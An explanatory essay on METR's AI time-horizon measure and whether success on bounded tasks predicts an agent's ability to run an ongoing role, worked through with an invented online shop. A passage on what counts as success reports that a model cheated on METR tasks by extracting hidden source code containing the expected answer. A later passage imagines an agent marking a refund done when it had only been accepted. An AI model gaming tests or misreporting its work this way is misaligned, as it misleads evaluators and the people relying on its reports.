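# Bounded tasks and ongoing roles: what AI time horizons say about holding a job

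## What a time horizon measures and how a role differs from a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software passes the model's choices to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model stops or runs out of budget. Agents write programs, analyse data and deal with customers, so employers who hire for this work have reason to ask how much of a job an agent could hold.

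The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to agents. It times the people and counts how often the agents succeed. Agents succeed less often as the human time goes up, and an agent's time horizon is the human task length at which its predicted success rate comes down to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the human time is there as a measure of difficulty. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, provided they resemble the test tasks. (METR reads the figure off a fitted curve, and the margin of error is wide for the longest tasks.)

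*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with tasks that ran from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a Python program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster, without breaking any of its existing functions, takes eight hours. These are all bounded tasks, meaning self-contained pieces of work with a start, an endpoint and a test of success. For METR's tasks, a program can usually apply that test.

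METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, then at the frontier, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of long tasks, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours on its earlier suite were unreliable. The new suite measures longer horizons, but most of its human completion times are estimates, as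 Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The "week" in that title is loose, since 27 hours is under three and a half eight-hour days and the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length.

### The horizon is not working time

MIT Technology Review remarked that people often misinterpret METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For someone thinking about jobs, the most important misreading is that a 27-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for 27 hours before it needs a person. METR rejects this reading. The 27 hours refers to how long the work would take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. An agent working five times faster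 would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. Repeating a one-minute check unattended for a month would not be grounds for raising an agent's horizon.

In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave a better description of the horizon, as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could do one each and finish within the hour. METR's example of a properly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

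This makes it hard to infer from a time horizon whether an AI could do a job. A month of someone's work is mostly a series of related tasks, rather than one long task in METR's sense or a thousand separate maths problems. What the person does on Monday affects what they have to do on Thursday.

### What changes when the work has no end

An ongoing role is responsibility for a continuing state of affairs, with no endpoint at which the work is complete. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, gives a good reason not to treat a role as a very long task beyond the right-hand edge of METR's chart. It sorts work by what must happen before the agent's responsibility ends. Responsibility for a long series of dependent steps ends when the agent submits its result, however hard the steps were. Keeping a service within its operating limits may take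 only a short run each week, but the agent remains responsible all quarter. Whether work has an endpoint is therefore separate from how long or difficult it is.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, has an exact version of this distinction. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call a problem episodic when the interaction breaks naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Every episode reaches a terminal state at some final step $T$, and the agent's return from step $t$ is a finite sum of rewards:

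$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

A continuing problem has no terminal state. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* sets a level of Super Mario, which ends in death or at the finish, against automated stock trading, which just carries on. With no $T$, the plain sum stops being useful. A shop that clears $50 a day for ever and one that clears $60 a day for ever both have an infinite total, although the second is plainly the better run. There are two usual repairs. One multiplies a reward $k$ steps further off by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so that the sum stays finite:

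$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, the two shops have discounted totals of $5,000 and $6,000. The other method ignores totals and compares long-run averages, here $50 and $60 a day. Both methods change what is being measured. An episode can be judged pass or fail when it ends, but a continuing problem doesn't end, so it can only be scored on how well it goes over time, as an average rate or a weighted sum.

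To measure a time horizon, METR has to know whether the agent finished the task and how long a person took to finish it. Both require an endpoint, which an ongoing role doesn't have. If someone has run a shop for nine years, that is how long they have held the role, not how long it took to complete.

People often put endpoints on roles, through contracts, financial years and quarterly reviews. Xu and colleagues assume that an ongoing responsibility comes with an agreed interval and terms for closing or renewing it, and E-Commerce Bench, one of the tests in their survey, covers a simulated year of running an online business. Such an endpoint restores a $T$ at which an evaluator can score the agent, but it doesn't restore a human duration that reflects difficulty. Good and bad shopkeepers both take twelve months to run a shop for twelve months, so the calendar time doesn't show how hard the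 work is, whereas the time a person needs to fix a bug does. Their paid hours would be little better, because they mostly reflect how busy the shop is. The year-end cutoff is also imposed from outside the work, so an agent could look good on 31 December even if it had let the stock run down and left the suppliers' invoices for its successor to deal with in January.

That mess is an example of inherited state, meaning the records, stock, promises and errors that earlier work leaves to later work. Episodic problems don't carry it over, because each episode starts afresh. Neither do METR's tests, in which an agent makes six independent runs at each task, so a mistake in one run cannot affect the next. In a role, nothing resets. If an agent tells a customer on Monday that a refund will arrive by Friday and doesn't record the promise, its own omission makes the customer's message the next week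 harder to handle. Inherited state can also help. METR advises readers to picture its human comparison as a new hire or a freelance contractor, because its tasks deliberately leave out the earlier conversations and familiarity that most real work draws on. A person nine months into a role has all of that, but a test with fresh starts cannot show whether an agent builds up anything similar.

Roles also include work that nobody assigns, where the difficulty lies in noticing that there is something to do. METR's tasks, by contrast, begin with instructions. In OSWorld 2.0, another test that Xu and colleagues discuss, a revised budget appears in a team chat while the agent is filling in a purchase order, and the agent has to reconsider entries it has already made. In VibeLifeBench, which simulates weeks of personal assistance, some changes come with no notification, so the agent finds them only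 if it thinks to look.

Holding a role also involves staying successful. Xu and colleagues mention a phone task from the AndroidWorld test that counts as complete once the right message is in the phone's database, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the pass. But someone responsible for keeping a popular item in stock may have it on the shelf on Tuesday and run out by Friday. On many days, the right action is to order nothing. A task-based score has no natural way to count a correct decision to leave things alone.

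Time horizons are still relevant to roles, because most roles include many bounded tasks, and an agent that cannot do those tasks cannot do the job. How much of the job those tasks make up is an open question, and it is hard to discuss without some numbers.

### The example shop

Take an invented role: running a small online shop. Every month it brings the following assigned work, with durations in skilled-human time.

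| Task | Number per month | Human time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, such as answering a customer or processing a return | 200 | 10 minutes | 33 h 20 min |
| Medium tasks, such as reconciling a supplier's account or writing a product page | 20 | 1 hour | 20 h |
| One long task, preparing the month's accounts and the next buying plan | 1 | 10 hours | 10 h |
| All assigned work | 221 | | about 63 h |

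The role also includes upkeep, which no assigned task covers. Someone has to notice that returns of one product are creeping up, decide whether an angry customer or a late delivery comes first, keep the records straight, remember what the shop has promised to whom, and sometimes decide to do nothing. Upkeep is not in the table because it has no count and no agreed duration. Even if it takes only a few minutes a day, it is not a small part of the role, since a missed reorder can cost the shop more than a dozen clumsy emails would.

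If a horizon measured on software tasks carried over to shopkeeping (METR itself expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work), the 27-hour figure would allow two quick readings that conflict. One is that the agent cannot run the shop for a month, because a month of assigned work comes to 63 hours, which is more than 27. The other is that it can, because the longest single task takes ten hours, which is less than 27, so the agent is more likely than not to manage any given task.

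The first reading treats the month as one task, which is the same mistake as counting a thousand maths problems as one long task. It also leads to silly predictions. Getting from 27 hours to 63 takes about 1.2 doublings, or some four and a half months at the current pace, so an employer could name the week next spring when agents become fit to run the shop for a month. A shop with twice as many ten-minute tasks, but otherwise the same, would have about 97 hours of work a month and would have to wait about two months longer, even though none of its tasks would be harder.

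The second reading is consistent with METR's definition and is the more reasonable of the two. But it goes from "more likely than not on each task" to "can run the shop" without accounting for how 221 chances to fail add up, or how a failure in one task affects the next. It also leaves out upkeep. An agent might answer all 200 messages well but let the shop run out of its best-selling product because no message was about stock.

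A role like this raises two questions. The first is whether an agent's time horizon, which METR measures on bounded tasks, can predict its competence in the role. If it can, an employer could use published figures, with corrections, instead of paying for a trial. The second is what a time horizon for the role itself would mean, since the role has no completion time. It might be the number of months an agent keeps the shop in good order before a person has to step in, or how far ahead the consequences of its decisions can lie before it starts to handle them badly. These measures could give different results. An agent that never looks past the current week might run the shop without trouble all summer but have nothing to sell in December.

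## Reading a horizon figure before applying it to a job

An agent with a 27-hour horizon is more likely than not to finish the shop's ten-hour task, but few shopkeepers would hand over the accounts knowing only that. They would want to know how likely the agent is to finish that task, and the one-hour and ten-minute tasks too. METR's method gives a success rate for a task of any length, but it needs a second number besides the horizon, and the rates are much more reliable for some lengths than for others.

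### From timed people to a success rate

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. They get largely the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so one very slow person counts for less than in an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. If METR has no usable time for a task, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's.

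Each of the agent's runs at a task (about eight in the original study by Kwa and colleagues, six now) counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, and for those METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. It then fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

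Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR estimates the other two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, for each agent. When $t = h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. An agent with a large $\beta$ completes almost every task shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer, whereas one with a small $\beta$ fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

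Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot on everyday work, and the 80% horizon supplies the missing information. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. (The fifth is an illustration, but Kwa and colleagues did find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.) The curve reaches 0.8 when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Getting from 27 hours down to 5.4 takes 2.32 halvings, so $\beta$ is 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.60 per doubling of task length. The shop's ten-hour task is 1.43 halvings below the horizon, which gives

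$$p = \sigma(0.60 \times 1.43) \approx 0.70$$

The same calculation gives 94% for a one-hour task and 98.8% for a ten-minute one. Halving the time a task takes a human multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

Real models don't all have a ratio of five. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. But in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a sensitivity analysis from March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours for 50% and about an hour and ten minutes for 80%, a ratio of ten. Here is what that ratio would do to an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

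| Task in the example shop | Success if the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours | Success if the 80% horizon is 2.7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long (10 hours) | 70% | 65% |
| Medium (1 hour) | 94% | 88% |
| Short (10 minutes) | 98.8% | 95.5% |

The ten-hour figure hardly changes, but the failure rate on ten-minute tasks rises from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 22. Short tasks make up most of the shop's work, so an employer who knows only the 50% horizon doesn't know the failure rate that matters most to them.

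### The short end of the curve

Some of that ratio of ten may come from the curve rather than the agent. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An employer would do better to treat the two columns of the table as a rough range than to choose between them.

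Human time is also a poor guide to the difficulty of tasks about as long as the shop's short ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship bend to fit the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the strongest models, their curves nearly coincide with the simpler ones, so the finding has little effect on estimates of long horizons. But a shopkeeper can't infer much about the relative difficulty of two kinds of customer query from the fact that one takes five minutes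 and the other takes twenty-five.

A shopkeeper might prefer a 99% horizon, since getting one refund in twenty wrong would be hard to accept. METR agrees in its January note that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes for the agent in the first column, but METR doesn't publish such figures because it can't check them. It would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. An agent that really fails 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

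The 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement either. METR fits only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the predicted success on short ones, and an agent that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The 98.8% in the table is therefore mostly an extrapolation. The shop could get better evidence by having someone check the agent's answers on its 200 short tasks a month.

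### What the percentage is a percentage of

METR's data suggest that a model often passes or fails a given task every time it tries, so a 70% chance of success on the monthly accounts may not mean seven good months in ten. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set, where 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. That share would be about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on task length.

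When a task recurs, much of the uncertainty is about whether the agent can do it at all. With a shop's monthly accounts, for example, the agent will probably either succeed most months or fail most months. The shopkeeper can therefore learn more from one carefully checked trial than a 70% success rate would suggest, but letting the agent try again after a failure is less likely to help.

### Whose hours the horizon counts

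Time horizons are based on how long a task takes someone new to the work, so an estimate from the person who already does the job can give the formula a badly wrong input. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

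If the ten hours for the shop's accounts and buying plan were how long the work took someone who had run the shop for nine years, a capable newcomer might need 50 to 180 hours. With the slope from the first column of the table, the agent's chance of success would then drop from 70% to between 37% and 16%. The 180-hour estimate is probably too pessimistic for a small shop, where there is less to know than in a large body of code. But the difference would matter even if the newcomer took only two or three times as long, and an experienced shopkeeper may not notice how much they rely on knowing things like which supplier always invoices late. The durations in the example shop are therefore meant as a skilled newcomer's times.

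The people in METR's human comparison also failed often on longer tasks. In the two sets of these tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, only 286 of 558 human attempts met the pass mark. METR left the failures out of its human times because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But some failures are informative, since a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. Leaving out such failures probably makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are.

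### Which work was in the test

None of the shop's assigned work is software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the 27-hour horizon may not apply to it, even if the human times are correct. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work in 2025, horizons for mathematics were roughly the same as for software, but according to the January note, those for visual computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

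For the shop, AI could therefore be much less reliable at clicking through a supplier's website than at reading the supplier's account as text. Dividing the 27-hour horizon by 40 gives about 40 minutes, and dividing it by 100 gives about 16. With the same slope, success on a ten-minute task would be between 60% and 77%, rather than 98.8%. The ratio comes from 2025 models and may well have narrowed since, so these numbers show a possible risk but don't reliably predict current performance.

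An employer can correct for a shorter horizon, but no correction factor will help in domains where the length of a task barely predicts success. METR mentions in its January note that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, had no correlation with the success rate. METR couldn't explain this. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time was also a weak predictor of AI success in METR's own work on understanding videos and in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The Mertens result is more worrying for the shop, because its work looks more like a broad range of office tasks than like METR's suite.

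METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons across many domains, though the horizons differ in length. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, objected in a comment on Transformer, a publication about AI, that many of those horizons rest on annotators' guesses instead of timed people, and that AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks. If he is right, the similar growth is weaker evidence that the figures apply to other work, because the estimates may share the same errors. His objection doesn't show that progress elsewhere is slower, but it means that an employer with unusual work has little evidence to rely on except a trial.

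### How wide the interval is

METR calculates a 95% interval for each horizon by redrawing its task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much the horizon varies. For Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, Opus 4.6's chance of finishing a ten-hour task could be anywhere from about 40% to about 75%.

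The intervals are so wide mainly because METR had few long tasks, so each one strongly affected the result. Its early 2026 suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The older suite had even fewer long tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only six samples behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and noted that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. In the March analysis, METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it had never made public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from excluding a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how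 much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Many human times are also guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the early 2026 suite lack a valid measured time. These are mostly long tasks, which have the greatest influence on a frontier model's horizon. When METR compared its experts' estimates with measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A reader who sees a long horizon should therefore check how many tasks near that length people have been timed completing.

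The horizon also depends on what METR counts as success. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Figures from different task suites are also not strictly comparable. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it acknowledged that the new pool of tasks slightly changed what it was estimating. The 27-hour figure is based on harder tasks, which raises the same problem, so an employer shouldn't attribute the whole gap between 12 and 27 hours to better models.

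### What the 2026 reanalyses changed

METR's interval covers the choice of tasks but leaves out errors in the human times and the choice of curve. METR examined both in March, after correcting a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times, carrying their uncertainty through to the horizons and bringing in the failed attempts. The effects on 50% horizons were as follows:

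| Change to the analysis | Source | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fitting mistake | METR | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Use other reasonable curves | METR | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Cap human times at eight hours | METR | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjust for random error in human times | METR | Down by roughly 25–40% for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
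| Take failed human attempts into account | ErnestScribbler | Up by 28–47% |
| Suppose a consistent error as large as the spread between people | ErnestScribbler | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |

Adjusting for random error pushes horizons down because the longest recorded task times are more likely to be too long than too short, either because someone was unusually slow or because an expert guessed too high. The longest tasks are therefore probably somewhat shorter than METR recorded, and the agents that pass them look somewhat better than they are. Adjusting for failed human attempts pushes horizons up. Applying only the correction that suits one's expectations would be a mistake, and adding them all together would not be much better, because nobody has tested them jointly. METR concluded that most of its alternatives lowered recent horizons but kept them inside the existing intervals.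 ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened those intervals by 14%.

The trend holds up much better. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had already found almost the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days), and Nguyen and Fithian change the curve but don't challenge the exponential growth. One reason is that if METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Horizons also grew by a factor of more than 3,000, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, so an error of a factor of 2.3 is minor by comparison.

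An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. METR raised a similar concern in its January note, that systematically misjudging the lengths of long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months is more exposed to this problem than the older one of seven months, because more of the tasks behind it have estimated times. Even a well-established past trend leaves the future uncertain. Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

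At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals a little over four months of progress. Someone planning several years ahead could ignore that, but a shopkeeper deciding this month could not, because the same error would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours, and the agent's chance of finishing the accounts to 53% or 83%.

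## Dividing a role into tasks and finding what is left over

METR's success rates apply to tasks, so applying them to a job requires a list of its tasks. The example shop came with one, but real jobs often don't, and the answer depends on how someone divides the work. If a shopkeeper lists "customer service, 33 hours", that item is longer than a 27-hour horizon, but if they list the same work as 200 ten-minute messages, every item is far shorter than the horizon.

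### Where one task ends and the next begins

METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. The same rule covers any work that people could trivially split into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words of text for facts. The shopkeeper can apply this rule to a job by asking whether different people could do the parts of an item without speaking to each other.

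Most customer messages are separate tasks. A return on Tuesday has nothing to do with a change of address on Wednesday. But messages that depend on each other can form a single task. Suppose a customer disputes a refund over eight emails in three weeks, and each reply depends on what the shop conceded in the one before. This is closer to one 80-minute task with long pauses than to eight ten-minute tasks. The shopkeeper should count each dispute like this as one task, because an agent that starts afresh with each email may well contradict itself.

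The ten-hour task may be one task or two. Suppose the accounts take six hours and the buying plan four. If the planner needs only the month's totals, these are two tasks. But if the planner also needs to know that lamp sales fell because the product page was broken for a week, which the bookkeeper happened to notice but had nowhere to record, it is safer to leave the ten hours as one task.

Over a year, the shop's list comes to 2,652 tasks and 760 hours, but the longest task still takes only ten hours. Some people do have tasks that last a year or more. Cotra suggests a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough, and *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, mentions the five years or so that Claude Shannon took to discover information theory. Sixty people working for a month each could not have done the same. The essay also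 questions whether such lengths measure difficulty. Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage, and it makes little sense to call that three-fifths as hard as Shannon's work.

### The case that roles come apart

O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, breaks each occupation into tasks and rates them for relevance, importance and frequency. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used these lists to build a test of AI models for OpenAI. From the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by the ratings, could be done on a computer.

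Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and people and chose the better piece. Each comparison took them over an hour.

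In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Later models have passed 50%, and the best reached roughly 74% in updated results. The most recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models with each other, so it gives no win rate against professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866 points on a chess-style Elo scale, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

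GDPval win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, which is one way the results fit the horizon picture. But the task lengths are uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of five hours for the public tasks, while newer expert estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) have a median of 2.34 hours for the same set. Putting GDPval tasks into METR's formula is therefore likely to produce errors at least as large as this difference. *Joules-to-GDP* also adds 83 tasks, with a median length of four hours, from another 36 occupations, including purchasing managers, whose work resembles part of the shopkeeper's.

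Professionals in 80 occupations have drawn self-contained deliverables from their jobs. This is good evidence that roles contain many bounded tasks, but weaker evidence that they contain little else. GDPval's public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. With five public tasks per occupation, coverage was bound to be low, so the missing 86% doesn't show that the rest of the work is hard to divide into bounded tasks.

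Cotra argues more generally that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. People can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, because the right next step depends on everything that came before it. Writing a simple browser game takes about eight hours and has recognisable parts, but the parts affect one another, and one person would probably finish it fastest. A month-long project benefits from a design document and a list of tickets, and several people can work on it at once. Projects that take years of labour nearly always have to be broken up. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

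If an extreme version of this is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide the work, others would carry out the pieces, and with good records no single agent would need to understand the whole project. The shop's agents would only need to handle tasks much shorter than 80 hours, since nothing on its list takes longer than ten.

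Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a reason to expect large systems to divide into parts this way in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building in which heat spreads quickly within each room and slowly through the walls. Each room's temperature behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, but over a long period it also depends on the overall temperatures in the rest of the building.

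A shop is much like this. On any given day, writing a product page and reconciling a supplier's account barely affect each other. Over a quarter they do, because both affect the shop's cash and stock, but whoever plans the next order can mostly work from the balances without reading every email. A task list is less reliable over longer periods, because the weak links that someone can ignore for a week matter over a year. Near-decomposability is therefore a better argument for dividing up the shop's week than its year.

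### What the list leaves out

GDPval excluded work that relies on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. In the shop, that would rule out most refunds and any negotiation with a supplier. GDPval's requests also included everything the model needed. To test how much this mattered, GDPval cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these shorter requests, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better, but a real to-do list is usually closer to the short version, with items like "Sort out the March invoice" that are complete instructions only to someone who knows what went wrong in March.

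Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a similar point soon after METR's first paper, in an essay about the missing "ten-minute AGI". Epoch asked why people were still writing their own emails if models could do most one-hour tasks. It attributed this partly to METR's tasks being mostly software, partly to reliability, and partly to real tasks coming bundled together. Replying to an email about a possible job takes a few minutes, but the writer has to know whether they want the job and when they are free. Following up on a project requires knowing what the two people said when they last met. A company can easily give an agent access to a calendar, but it would have to record the conversations to share them with the agent, which would create privacy and security problems.

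The essay also considers splitting jobs into one-second actions. Every job consists of such actions, but being able to do each of them is clearly not enough to do every job, because cutting work that finely makes each piece depend on all the others and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Months of work can still divide well into days even if an hour of it doesn't divide into seconds, so Cotra and Epoch are less opposed than they seem. The useful question for an employer is how much someone has to know about the rest of the job to do one item properly. Even a two-minute email can require a lot of that knowledge.

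Listing a role's tasks is also harder when the work depends on other people. Some of the tests that Xu and colleagues survey include coworkers. In TheAgentCompany, the agent can't continue with certain tasks until it gets information from a simulated coworker. EntCollabBench states a business goal and gives each agent only its own department's tools, so the agents have to work out who should do what. A bounded task can therefore include collaboration, but the designers of these tests had to invent the coworkers along with the task, whereas a shopkeeper can't specify in advance how or when a supplier will respond to a complaint.

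Someone also has to choose the tasks and put them in order. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, yet people still set the research priorities and judged the results. Even heavy use of agents on tasks is therefore weak evidence that they can run the whole operation. That people kept those decisions doesn't prove that agents couldn't make them, since a company may have other reasons for the arrangement. Cotra doubts that splitting work into tasks will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out might itself take two months.

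Checking the results takes time too. In GDPval, GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average, but an expert took 109 minutes to review one. If the expert reviews every deliverable and redoes those that lose to the human version, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. GPT-5 won only 39% of the time, so better models would save more. But with the same review time, even a model that won every time would make the process only about 3.6 times faster. An owner who works alone may not think of reviewing as a separate job, but it becomes one when they hand the tasks to someone else.

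As Cotra points out, agents are cheap and very patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams would put up with. A small shop might be able to write down most of what its owner knows about suppliers and customers in a few days. That would supply much of the missing context, but somebody would still have to decide what to do next.

### Putting upkeep on the list

The obvious way to cover the rest is to make upkeep a recurring task. The shopkeeper writes "review the state of the shop each morning", allows 15 minutes, and adds a checklist of stock levels, unanswered messages, promises due this week and unusual returns. Each review has a start, an endpoint and a human duration, and 30 of them add seven and a half hours to the month. Many well-run businesses rely on routines like this, and the review would catch most stock shortages before they happen.

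A morning review is worse at catching problems that don't show up on any single morning. Suppose the shop sells 100 of a product every month and customers usually return four. A bad batch doubles that to eight, which is about one extra return a week. On most mornings the reviewer still sees no returns or one. Even eight returns in a month could be bad luck. If returns are independent and average four a month, about one month in twenty will have eight or more. After two months the shop has sixteen returns instead of eight, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

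Someone can spot this in a minute, but only if they have two months of usable records and think to compare them. METR's rule would count the 60 reviews as a 15-minute task done 60 times, which describes the labour fairly but leaves out the connection between the reviews.

The records also have to be right. Xu and colleagues distinguish between actions that an agent has attempted, actions the software has accepted, actions that have taken effect, and actions whose effect somebody has checked. If an agent marks a refund as done when the payment system has only accepted the request, the money may never arrive, and whoever does the next morning's review will have no reason to look into it.

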